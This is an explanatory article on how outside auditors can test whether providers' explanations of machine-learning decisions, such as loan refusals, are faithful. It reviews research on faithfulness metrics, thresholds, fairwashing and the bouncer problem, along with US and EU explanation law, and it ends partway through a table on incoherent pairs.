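# Auditing explanations from an outside provider: accepting or rejecting them for faithfulness

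## What does it mean to audit an explanation, and why would anyone need to?

Auditing an explanation means checking, from outside, whether the reason someone gives for a machine's decision is true of that machine. Machine-learning models are programs that learn from past cases how to sort new ones. Banks, employers and public agencies use them to help decide who gets credit, a job interview or a benefit, and many send an explanation with the decision. The person who receives the explanation can seldom test it, but an auditor can try to, and then accept or reject it.

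Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan, and the bank writes that income was the reason. That may be true, or the model may have relied on the applicant's zip code and the bank chose not to say so. The applicant can't tell which, because the letter would be the same in both cases and they can't see the model.

The bank in this case is the provider, the party that runs the model and explains its decisions. The auditor is an outside party, such as a regulator or a consumer group, that checks those explanations. The model is a function *f* that takes an applicant's details *x* (income, debts, years at the current address and so on) and returns a decision *f(x)*.

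Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, apply the term to a model's behavior on a single input and show that established tests of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. For example, low income is a plausible reason for refusing a loan, so a bank could give it convincingly even if its model had ignored income.

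### Four forms of explanation

Nobody can summarize a complicated model's whole behavior in a letter, so most explanations are local, meaning they concern one decision. Four forms are relevant to what follows.

| Form | What it contains | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | A number for each input, for its share in the decision | Income −0.6, existing debt −0.3, years at address +0.1 |
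| Local rule with its region | A simple rule, plus the range of similar cases in which it should match the model | Among applicants who earn under $35,000 and owe over $10,000, the model refuses |
| Selected part of the input | The words or fields that mattered, without numbers | From the applicant's cover note: "between jobs since March" |
| Counterfactual | A change to the input that would have reversed the decision | With $10,000 more income, the applicant would have got the loan |

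Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, produce feature scores. A third, Anchors, produces a region and one answer for every case inside it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, build their theory on the second form, defining a local explanation as a region *R* around the case *x*, paired with a simple classifier *g* that should agree with *f* inside *R*. Anchors fits this definition directly, and LIME fits with some interpretation, because its scores amount to a linear rule that holds near *x*. SHAP does not fit, because nobody can say which region its scores cover or which rule they represent.

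How much an auditor can check depends on the form of the explanation. A counterfactual is a definite claim, and half of it is easy to test. The auditor adds $10,000 to the income, runs the model, and sees whether the answer changes. Establishing whether this was the *smallest* change that would have worked is much harder. A feature score of −0.6 is vaguer. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a reader may take a list of scores as a forecast of how the model's output moves when each input changes, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out the top few inputs, and that the list doesn't show which reading is correct.

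### Why not take the bank's word for it?

In some settings there is little reason to distrust an explanation. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand it, and engineers debugging their own model have nobody to deceive. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls such settings cooperative. Its standard example of the opposite, an adversarial setting, is the refused loan. The bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has an interest in giving an explanation that nobody can contest. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give the example of a company that screens job applications by machine. The company would like its hiring to look fair, and it controls both the model and the software that generates the explanations.

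The obvious worry is that a provider will invent an explanation, but Bordt and colleagues argue that there is a more awkward problem even when the provider doesn't lie. A complicated function has no single true reason for its output at a given point. There is no unique mathematical way to divide responsibility for a refusal among twenty inputs, so every explanation method adds its own assumptions, and different assumptions give different answers. Whoever chooses the method therefore influences the explanation.

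They back this with small experiments. Four explanation methods, applied to the same person and the same model, gave four different sets of feature scores. One version of SHAP gave the first input a heavy weight, while DiCE gave the ninth the most. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs per person, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. Each was a true statement of what would have changed the decision, and the bank needs only one for its letter.

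A provider that commits to a single explanation method can still influence the explanations it gives. On a diabetes dataset, two quite different kinds of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP explained a shared prediction differently for each. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. The bank could have chosen a model that was about as accurate but produced different explanations. SHAP also compares each person with a reference group, and in a toy example, changing that group moved almost all the weight from one input to the other without changing the model.

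Bordt and colleagues accept that these methods measure different properties of the model, so their disagreement doesn't prove any of them wrong. They reply that this supports their case, because a provider with a stake in the outcome can choose whichever respectable method suits it. That seems right, but the provider still isn't free to make false statements. If the bank writes that $10,000 more income would have brought the loan, an auditor with enough access can find out whether that is true. The experiments also use standard datasets, and several cover only single individuals. They show that providers have room to choose, but not how often they use it.

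A related practice is fairwashing, in which a company supplies fair-looking explanations for an unfair model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that this is possible.

### What the auditor gets to see

How much an auditor can do about any of this depends on access. From least to most, an auditor may have:

1. one decision with its explanation, which is what the applicant holds;
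2. many such pairs, for people the auditor did not choose, as when a consumer group collects its members' letters;
3. free queries, meaning that the auditor can make up any applicant and ask for the decision and the explanation;
4. the model itself, perhaps with its source code and training data.

A single letter is very weak evidence, because a provider can always craft one local explanation that hides a discriminatory input. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) reports this result, which is due to Le Merrer and Trédan. Many letters are better evidence, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study this second level. They consider it the most realistic because providers disclose as little as they can, and a company that regards its model as valuable property will resist publishing it.

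Moving from collected letters to free queries helps an auditor more than it may seem. An auditor who has only letters and wants to know what a higher income would have done must wait for a similar applicant with a higher income. If queries are allowed, the auditor can take the refused application, raise the income by $10,000, leave everything else alone and ask again. Researchers call such a controlled change a perturbation.

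An auditor who queries the model still depends on the provider, because the provider computes the answers. If the provider used a different model to answer the auditor, no number of queries would reveal the switch. A trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries instead, but that is a procedural solution rather than a statistical one.

An auditor with full access can read the code and check directly that the explanation software uses a standard method with sensible settings. Bordt and colleagues warn that even full access does not provide a "correct" explanation to compare with the bank's letter, for the reason already given.

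### Auditing the explanation or auditing the model

Much of the research with both "auditing" and "explanations" in its title assumes the explanations are honest and uses them to investigate the model, rather than auditing the explanations themselves. In *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), for example, an auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one particular input, such as the zip code, which can stand in for race in loan decisions. A simple way to test this without explanations is to submit pairs of applicants who are identical except for the zip code and look for a pair with different outcomes. If 1% of all such pairs would show a difference, about 300 random pairs will include at least one with 95% probability.

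Honest explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Suppose the model is linear: it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and refuses anyone below a cutoff. The nearest applicant who would have been accepted lies straight across the decision boundary from the refused applicant, so the difference between the two is proportional to the list of weights. If the bank returns that nearest applicant as its counterfactual and the zip code is unchanged, the weight on the zip code is zero, so one query is enough to check whether the model uses it. For a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, the explanation is the path the case took through the tree. On a credit-default dataset with a tree of 1,030 nodes, the auditor of Yadav and colleagues needed 54 queries on average, while random testing needed 905.

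All of this assumes a truthful provider. Yadav and colleagues also consider a provider that gives correct decisions with false explanations, and find that most of the reduction in queries disappears. To check an Anchors explanation, the auditor samples cases from the region it covers and counts how often the model gives the answer the explanation states. By the standard bound they use, estimating that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 cases, while answering the zip-code question without explanations takes about 300 pairs. They advise auditors who expect lies to do without the explanations.

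Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner who can query the model freely should always ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. This advice is hard to fault for finding discrimination. Direct testing can establish whether the bank's model uses zip codes, but not whether the letter this applicant received is true. The applicant will act on that letter by saving more, correcting an error in the file or giving up. Many would-be auditors also can't query the model freely and have only the letters. In a growing number of cases, the bank has to send the letter.

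### Where the law requires reasons

In the United States, a creditor that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons in an adverse action notice. This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and is implemented by Regulation B, which is still in force. The creditor has 30 days after an application is complete to notify the applicant of its decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under this requirement, faithfulness takes priority over plausibility. If the age of the applicant's car was a real reason, the creditor must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it bears on creditworthiness.

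The bureau confirmed in 2022 that the duty also covers complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues explain that the withdrawal did not change the duty itself. A 2026 rule that cut back other parts of Regulation B also left the duty unchanged.

A creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the single word "income" can be enough as a stated reason. The CFPB also does not prescribe one way of selecting the reasons. It lets the creditor pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for applicants at or just above the passing score or for all applicants. These two comparisons can rank the reasons differently. Suppose the applicant scored 20 points for income and 15 for length of residence. If applicants at or just above the passing score average 30 and 28, residence shows the bigger gap,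 13 points against 10. If all applicants average 38 and 27, income does, 18 against 12. The creditor may put either first. The notice has room for about four reasons, so the creditor would probably list both, which reduces but does not remove the problem that Bordt and colleagues describe.

The law is less settled in the European Union. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when the decision rests on a high-risk system of most of the kinds listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty to explain falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the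 system, which is the bank in the loan case.

The Act's general date of application was August 2, 2026, and the Austrian social ministry's consumer manual, Sozialministerium (2025), gave that date for Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. The National Law Review notes that credit assessment is among the uses affected. The amendment sets no new date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right it grants has formally applied since August 2026. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that nobody can invoke the right before December 2027. Even after that, under the amended Article 111, the Act will generally cover a system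 already on the market only once its design changes significantly.

A refused borrower in Europe may be more likely to get an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organization, describes the most important case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An algorithm had judged a woman too poor a risk for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain, citing trade secrets among other defenses. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so the privacy law may still be the relevant one for many automated credit decisions. Neither Article 86 nor the American comment gives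 outsiders a test for whether a stated reason is accurate or merely convenient.

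## How does a verdict differ from an average score?

To test a single explanation in the bank's letters, an auditor runs the model on dozens or hundreds of inputs, some of which fit the explanation and some of which don't. The bank sends thousands of explanations, which produces more results than anyone can read, so the auditor has to combine them twice, first over the inputs tried for each explanation and then over all the explanations. Most measures of faithfulness take a mean both times and end in a quality score, such as 0.87. To accept or reject anything, the auditor also needs a cutoff, and which of two providers looks worse can depend on when in the calculation the auditor applies it.

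### Scoring a single explanation

Shanklin and colleagues give a general recipe for scoring one explanation, which they call the faithfulness functional. It has three ingredients. The comparisons are the other inputs on which the auditor runs the model. The assessment is a number for how well the model's output on one such input agrees with the explanation. The aggregation turns all those numbers into one. In symbols:

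Faith(e; x, s) = A [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation of the decision on input x, and s is the model's score for that decision, such as the probability it gives to a refusal. Each comparison ω comes from a distribution ν. The assessment is ℓ, and the aggregation is A.

A measure called explanation infidelity compares the change in the model's score that an explanation predicts with the change that actually occurs. Suppose the bank gives income a feature score of 0.3, meaning that the model's score for refusal would fall by 0.3 if the applicant had a typical income. The auditor makes that change, and the model's score falls by only 0.1, from 0.9 to 0.8. The explanation was off by 0.2, which squares to 0.04. The auditor repeats this for many changes and takes the mean of the squared errors.

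Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form. Seven aggregate by taking a mean, and the eighth takes a correlation. The main condition for an aggregation rule is that a better result on one comparison must never make the overall score worse. A rule that uses only the worst comparison also meets this condition, so on this account, failing an explanation for one bad result is as legitimate as averaging the results.

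The choice of comparisons and assessment method matters at least as much. Two other measures apply to explanations that pick out a few inputs. Sufficiency is how far the model's score falls when the auditor keeps only the named inputs, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness tests whether the named inputs are necessary. It is how far the score falls when the auditor removes them and keeps the rest, so a large fall is good. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no inputs and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

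| Scores the explanation gives to inputs 1–4 | Its top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The list 12, 3, 2, 1 gives the exact effect of removing each input on its own, so its infidelity is zero, but it ranks last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. With only inputs 1 and 2 left, the model's score drops to 1, because input 1 adds almost nothing when inputs 3 and 4 are both missing. The list 2, 4, 3, 1 scores best on sufficiency, and 2, 1, 4, 3 scores best on comprehensiveness.

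This case is constructed, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how often. There is a similar result for graph neural networks, which take a network of linked points, such as a molecule, as input. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found that faithfulness measures for these models are not interchangeable, since an explanation can score high on one and be unfaithful by another.

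Changing the cutoff won't fix this. The list 12, 3, 2, 1 would pass even the strictest cutoff for infidelity but only the loosest cutoffs for sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single measure is correct, because a list of scores can be read as different claims about the model. The auditor has to decide which claim to test, based on how people will use the explanation, before picking a cutoff.

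Averaging within a single explanation can also change the reasons an applicant reads. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing the reasons for a credit refusal, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The method starts from an approved reference profile and switches its factors to the applicant's values in every possible order. It then averages each factor's effect on the predicted risk across those orders and selects the factors with the largest averages as the reasons.

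Shanklin and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong, at least from the applicant's point of view. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. Credit history gets all 4 points in the half of the orders where it switches after credit use and none in the other half, so it averages 2. Credit use also averages 2. A notice with room for two reasons will therefore name late payments and inquiries, although correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4. If that figure was wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

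They don't conclude that the bank should rank factors by single changes instead. Suppose the model adds a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so a ranking by single changes would give neither factor any credit. Whoever chooses the average decides how to treat such combinations, and the applicant has no way of knowing about that decision.

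### Counting failures across many explanations

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg work with explanations that consist of a region R and a simple rule g. For each one they define the local loss, the share of cases in the region on which the rule and the model disagree:

L(x) = Pr [ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R ]

Here x is the applicant who received the explanation, and x′ is a random member of the population who falls in the same region. Suppose the bank's letter says that the model refuses applicants who earn under $35,000 and owe over $10,000. If the model in fact approves 3 in every 100 such people, the local loss is 0.03. (The published formula has f(x) where it should have f(x′). The definition in words makes the intention clear, and the slip matters, because an Anchors explanation repeats f(x) across its whole region and would have a loss of zero by the formula as printed.)

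The local loss is a mean over one region. The obvious next step would be to average it over all explanations, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg decide against that. A mean over explanations can't distinguish a provider with a few terrible explanations from one with many mediocre ones. They have the auditor fix a threshold γ (gamma) and count the explanations that reach it:

L_γ = Pr [ L(x) ≥ γ ]

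The explainability loss is the share of people whose explanation is wrong on at least a fraction γ of its region. Calculating it means averaging the errors within each explanation's region, then counting the explanations whose average is at least γ.

A stricter rule comes from Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. They borrow the setting of an auditor who must accept or reject a provider's explanations and apply it to graph neural networks that explain themselves. In such a model, one component picks out a part of the graph as the explanation, and another classifies the graph from that part. The auditor perturbs the graph G in various ways to get new graphs G′, and checks whether the model's answer changes. The rejection ratio for a set of n explanations is:

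Rejection ratio = (1/n) × the sum, over all n explanations, of max 1[ f(G′) ≠ f(G) ]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't, and the maximum is over all the perturbations tried on one graph. To test for sufficiency, the auditor keeps the explanation intact and alters the rest of the graph. The answer should stay the same, so the auditor can reject the explanation if even one perturbation changes the answer. To test for necessity, the auditor damages the explanation itself. The answer should then change, so the auditor can reject the explanation if even one perturbation leaves the answer unchanged.

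Azzolin and colleagues allow 50 perturbations per explanation. They also count an answer as changed when the model becomes very unsure, for example when its probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 with two classes. Even deciding whether the output changed therefore requires a cutoff.

They give two reasons for taking the maximum instead of the average. First, the size of the average change in predicted probability, which the usual measures report, depends on the distance formula and any rescaling, so there is no natural threshold for rejection. Second, many harmless perturbations can dilute the effect of a rare but important one. On a set of false explanations for a molecule classifier, one existing measure gave an average shift of 0.31 in the model's probabilities, which is hard to classify as a pass or a fail. With the same kind of perturbation, the strict rule rejected 99% of the set.

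Both L_γ and the rejection ratio are averages, since each assigns every explanation a 1 or a 0 and takes the mean. They differ from an ordinary mean score in when the threshold is applied. An ordinary mean score combines all the raw results before any cutoff. For L_γ, the auditor applies the cutoff once per explanation, after averaging over its region, while for the rejection ratio the auditor applies it to every output.

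The strict rule, which rejects on a single failure, is a threshold on the average score. If an auditor tries 50 cases and marks each failure 1 and each pass 0, "at least one failure" means the same as "a mean of at least 1/50", so γ is 0.02. With 500 cases, γ is 0.002. An auditor who tries more cases therefore applies a tougher standard, and rejection ratios from audits with different numbers of cases aren't comparable. L_γ keeps the threshold where the auditor set it, so extra cases only make the estimate more precise.

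What the auditor counts as a failure also differs. L_γ uses cases from the real population. Perturbed graphs may be unlike anything the model has processed, and Azzolin and colleagues accept that an answer may change for that reason alone. They prefer a test that sometimes rejects good explanations to one that accepts bad ones.

### Two providers with the same average

Suppose two providers each issue 1,000 explanations. Every explanation from provider A is wrong on 4% of its region. Provider B issues 960 explanations with no errors and 40 that are wrong everywhere. The mean local loss is 0.04 for both, so anyone who reads only the average will think they are equally good.

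| Summary of the 1,000 explanations | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean local loss | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| L_γ with γ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| L_γ with γ = 0.03 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Expected share rejected if one failure in 50 random cases is enough | 0.87 | 0.04 |

With the threshold at 0.1, none of A's explanations fail and 40 of B's do. This matches what the applicants experience, since 40 of B's received a letter that was entirely false. But the result depends on the threshold. At 0.03, all of A's explanations fail. The strict rule rejects about 87% of them, because an explanation that is wrong on 4% of its region passes 50 random cases with probability 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. B's failure rate stays at 0.04 throughout, because its explanations are either entirely right or entirely wrong.

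The mean local loss is the area under the curve of L_γ plotted against γ from 0 to 1. B's curve is flat at 0.04. A's curve stays at 1 up to γ = 0.04 and then drops to zero. The areas are equal, but the shapes are very different. An auditor who reports L_γ at three or four thresholds shows most of the curve's shape and is less tempted to choose the one threshold that suits a conclusion.

A single threshold loses information too. If B's 40 bad explanations had been wrong on 10% of their regions instead of everywhere, L_γ at 0.1 would still be 0.04. A provider that knows the threshold can also aim to stay just below it.

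Suppose an auditor tests one explanation with 50 probes and one gives a changed output, so the mean is 0.02. The auditor accepts the explanation if γ is 0.1, but rejects it under the strict rule. Which verdict is right depends on the explanation's wording. If the bank wrote that the model refuses *all* applicants who earn under $35,000 and owe over $10,000, one approved applicant proves the statement false. If the bank wrote that the model refuses nearly all of them, the applicant should expect an exception rate like one in 50. Many explanations are ambiguous between the two, and the verdict then depends on the auditor's rule. Announcing the rule in advance would be fairer to the provider.

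To reach a verdict on the provider from any of these figures, somebody has to decide how many failures are acceptable. An L_γ of 0.04, for example, means that 40 letters in 1,000 failed. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the auditor's task as estimating L_γ and leave open whether a given value is acceptable. That decision is partly legal. A regulator might tolerate a 4% failure rate in marketing messages but not in notices that have to give the actual reasons for a refusal.

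### When an average is the better tool

Developers who are choosing between explanation methods usually want a mean, because they don't need to reject any particular explanation and they want to notice small improvements. If a new version of LIME brings the typical local loss down from 0.08 to 0.05, the mean falls, while L_γ at 0.1 may not change. Small test sets make this worse. With 30 explanations, the share of failures can change only in steps of about 3 percentage points, whereas the mean reflects the size of every error. Azzolin and colleagues publish the raw scores alongside their rejection ratios, though they warn that continuous scores make it harder to decide when an explanation counts as unfaithful.

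Averages become riskier when they blend different properties. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combine two of them in a single Trust Score:

T = αR + βF, with α + β = 1

R is robustness. To measure it, the auditor adds a little random noise to the input, recomputes the explanation, and checks how much the feature scores shift. F is fidelity, which is meant to measure whether the explanation's top-ranked features drive the model's prediction. Both weights are one half by default, and the score for a dataset is the mean over its cases. The definition includes no pass mark, although the subtitle mentions "Trust Certification".

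They tested it on 253 records about food security in the regions of Madagascar. Each record had 83 features, which models used to predict one of four levels of malnutrition. They paired three kinds of model with SHAP and LIME, repeated this with versions of the models constrained to reduce overfitting, and audited 30 cases. The Trust Scores ranged from 0.640 to 0.871.

XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, got a Trust Score of 0.799 with SHAP, the third highest of the six original pairs. Its robustness was 0.978 and its fidelity 0.620. But for some cases SHAP had given every feature a score of zero, and an explanation that stays empty under noise counts as very robust. Ralinirina and colleagues report this themselves and advise caution with overfitted models. Someone who received only the figure 0.799 couldn't have known that some explanations were empty. They also couldn't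 tell from a score alone that a bank had blamed income in every letter with the same numbers. Those explanations would be perfectly stable, so with equal weights robustness alone would add 0.5 to the bank's Trust Score, whatever the model did.

The fidelity part has a more basic problem. The auditor replaces the k highest-ranked features with their average values and calculates:

F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k replaced)| / (|f(x)| + ε)

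The ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. By this formula, fidelity is close to 1 when replacing the top features barely changes the prediction, which indicates a bad explanation. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret high fidelity the opposite way. For the neural network with LIME, fidelity at k = 3 was 0.984, which they take to mean that LIME's top three features were really important. By the printed formula, it means that replacing those features moved the prediction by less than 2% on average. Unless their software computed something else, half of the Trust Score goes up when an explanation gets worse. A blended score makes such a mistake hard to notice, since the published results all fall between 0 and 1 and look reasonable. An auditor who had to set a separate pass mark for fidelity would at least have had to decide whether high or low values were good.

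The framework is a legitimate way to compare methods on the same data, and Ralinirina and colleagues point out that anyone can change the weights. But in a weighted sum, high stability can make up for a false reason, which an audit for faithfulness should never allow.

### Grading the test or grading the provider

The same rejection ratio can be good or bad, depending on where the explanations came from. Azzolin and colleagues use it both ways.

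One set of experiments used models trained to produce explanations that had nothing to do with how the models reached their answers. Every explanation was known to be false, so the ideal rejection ratio was 100%, and any shortfall counted against the test. Another set used models trained in the ordinary way. Nobody knew beforehand which of their explanations were false, and a high rejection ratio counted against the model. On handwritten digits, the proposed test rejected about 2% of one model's explanations and more than 99% of another's.

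The second kind of figure is hard to interpret without the first. One standard test rejected only about 5% of the deliberately false explanations for the molecule classifier. If an auditor ran that test on a provider's explanations and rejected 5%, the provider might be honest, or all of its explanations might be false. A high ratio on ordinary explanations is also ambiguous, because the test might simply reject everything, and such a test would score perfectly on the false set. An auditor therefore also needs to know how the test behaves on true explanations before using a ratio to accuse a provider.

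The same caution applies less strongly to L_γ, which is a property of the provider's explanations and is defined without reference to any test. The auditor estimates it from a sample. A rejection ratio always depends on both the explanations and the test, including which perturbations the test uses and how many.

### Filters that providers run on themselves

Some systems reject explanations without an auditor. They build on an older idea in machine learning, that a model should decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong and pass the case to a person. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to cases where the answer may be fine but the explanation is poor. Its system, REX, scores the quality of each explanation. If the score is below a threshold τ (tau), the model withholds both the explanation and the prediction.

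A small classifier computes the quality score from the explanation's feature scores, a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability. It is trained on examples labeled high or low quality. The operator can set the threshold τ to match the number of cases its staff can handle, or so that the share of rejections equals the share of poor explanations in the training data.

Stradiotti and colleagues tested REX on two medical datasets and three standard benchmarks. They labeled an explanation good only if it was not among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, and was plausible when compared with lists of features that should and should not matter. They report AUROC, the probability that the system scores a random good explanation above a random bad one, where 0.5 is chance. REX's AUROC ranged from 0.67 on breast cancer data to 0.99 on the COMPAS benchmark. The model's own confidence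 was a poor guide to the quality of its explanations. On sleep data, confidence had an AUROC of 0.24, so more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

They also had five people rate each of 1,050 SHAP explanations on a five-point scale. The explanations were for a model's estimates of the chance that a soccer shot would result in a goal, and an average rating below 3 counted as low quality. REX scored 0.64 at predicting these judgments, against 0.53 for the best alternative. That is a real improvement, since the other methods were close to guessing, but given one low-quality explanation and one better one, REX would still rank the wrong one higher about a third of the time.

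An earlier system, *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024), tries to repair poor explanations instead of withholding them. Computing SHAP exactly for an input with d features takes 2^d runs of the model, so developers sometimes train a second network to estimate the feature scores in one step. These estimates are occasionally bad. *Selective Explanations* predicts which ones are likely to be bad, either by training a network to predict the error or by training 20 copies of the estimating network and measuring how much their outputs differ. The operator decides what share of cases will keep the original estimate. The rest get a weighted mix of that estimate and a calculation that takes more compute.

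The test used 4,000 examples from each of four datasets and compared the guesses with a compute-intensive, high-quality SHAP calculation. The table gives the mean squared error for all the guesses and for the half that the system rated most reliable.

| Dataset | All cheap explanations | The most trusted half |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News (article sharing) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
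| Yelp (reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The selection clearly works, although the gain on the news data is small. It measures agreement with SHAP, so if SHAP gives a misleading account of the model, the best-rated explanations will be misleading in the same way.

Both systems assume a provider that wants good explanations, and they are useful to such a provider. A hospital that runs REX will send more of the doubtful cases to a doctor. But the systems can't replace an audit, as the labels used by Stradiotti and colleagues show. They marked the 10% least faithful explanations as bad, which is a relative standard, so a provider whose explanations were all false would still mark 90% of them as faithful enough. The soccer ratings measure whether people agreed with an explanation, which is plausibility. For the three standard benchmarks, they chose the features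 that should not matter based on fairness constraints and likely spurious correlations. If a model relies on such a feature, an explanation that reveals this scores lower for plausibility, so the filter may hold back the explanation an auditor would most like to see.

A filter also changes what reaches the auditor. Suppose provider B installs one and withholds 100 of its 1,000 explanations, including 30 of the 40 false ones. The 900 letters that went out contain 10 failures, so an auditor who samples only from them will find a failure rate of about 1.1%, down from 4%. The people who got letters are better off, but 100 applicants have no explanation from the system, and an American lender must still give a reason to each of them it refused. The auditor should therefore sample from all the decisions and report the number of withheld explanations alongside the number of failures.

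## What can be learned from decisions and explanations alone?

A refused applicant with one letter can check whether the stated reason fits the facts. If the letter gives an income under $35,000 as the reason but the applicant earns $50,000, the explanation is false. A letter that cites the applicant's good income can't explain a refusal. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proved that a provider can always pass these checks while its model decides on other grounds.

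### One person with one letter

Their title refers to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color. That is illegal, so he blames something else, such as white shoes. The visitor is wearing white shoes and is not getting in, so the reason fits everything the visitor knows, but the visitor doesn't know whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

Le Merrer and Trédan divide a model's inputs into legitimate ones, such as income and debts, and ones whose use the provider wants to hide, such as sex or age. They call a model legitimate if changing only the hidden inputs never changes its decision. The applicant submits one set of details, receives a decision and an explanation, and has to work out whether the bank's model is legitimate. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no method can determine this from a single decision and its explanation.

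The proof uses the fact that for any applicant and any decision, some legitimate model gives that decision. For example, a model could refuse only applicants with this exact combination of income, debts and other details, and approve everyone else. That example is extreme, but exactly half of all legitimate models refuse the applicant, because reversing every answer of a legitimate model that approves the applicant produces a legitimate model that refuses, and vice versa. The bank can therefore explain its decision with a reason that is true of some legitimate model that gives the same decision. An honest bank that actually ran that model could send the same letter.

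The theorem assumes that the provider meets strict requirements. It must always give an explanation that is as complete as possible and matches both the applicant's details and the decision. The explanation must also be logical, meaning that the decision follows whenever the reason holds. Real letters make weaker claims. For example, an American lender that gives "income" as a principal reason hasn't promised to refuse everyone with that income. Weaker claims are easier to make falsely, so the result covers such letters too.

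A reason that is true only of some absurd model can still sound ordinary. Le Merrer and Trédan show this with a construction for decision trees, though they don't guarantee that every invented reason will make sense to the person who gets it. Their theorem implies that one letter isn't enough for an honest bank to prove its honesty or for an applicant to expose a dishonest bank, but it doesn't show that any particular letter is false.

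### Two answers that contradict each other

The bouncer's story falls apart when the visitor sees someone else walk in wearing white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan call the formal version an incoherent pair: two people with the same legitimate details and different decisions. Suppose two applicants have the same income, debts and address history, and the bank approves the one aged 30 and refuses the one aged 60. No single model that relies only on the legitimate details could separate them, so the pair proves that something else played a part. (The auditor should make sure that the bank didn't replace its model between the two decisions, since an honest bank could then produce such a pair.)

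Every model that uses the hidden inputs has at least one incoherent pair. If it had none, everyone with the same legitimate details would get the same decision, and the model would be legitimate by definition. An auditor who could test every possible applicant could therefore always tell whether a model uses the hidden inputs. But 20 yes-or-no inputs allow about a million applicants, and most models have more inputs than that.

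To see how often a tester would come across a pair, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit data, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 inputs. They treated four inputs as ones a bank might want to hide. For each network, they set aside 50 customers, replaced each customer's four hidden values with those of each of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the decision changed.

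| Input swapped | Swaps that changed the decision | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding one | Pairs needed for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Foreign-worker status | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

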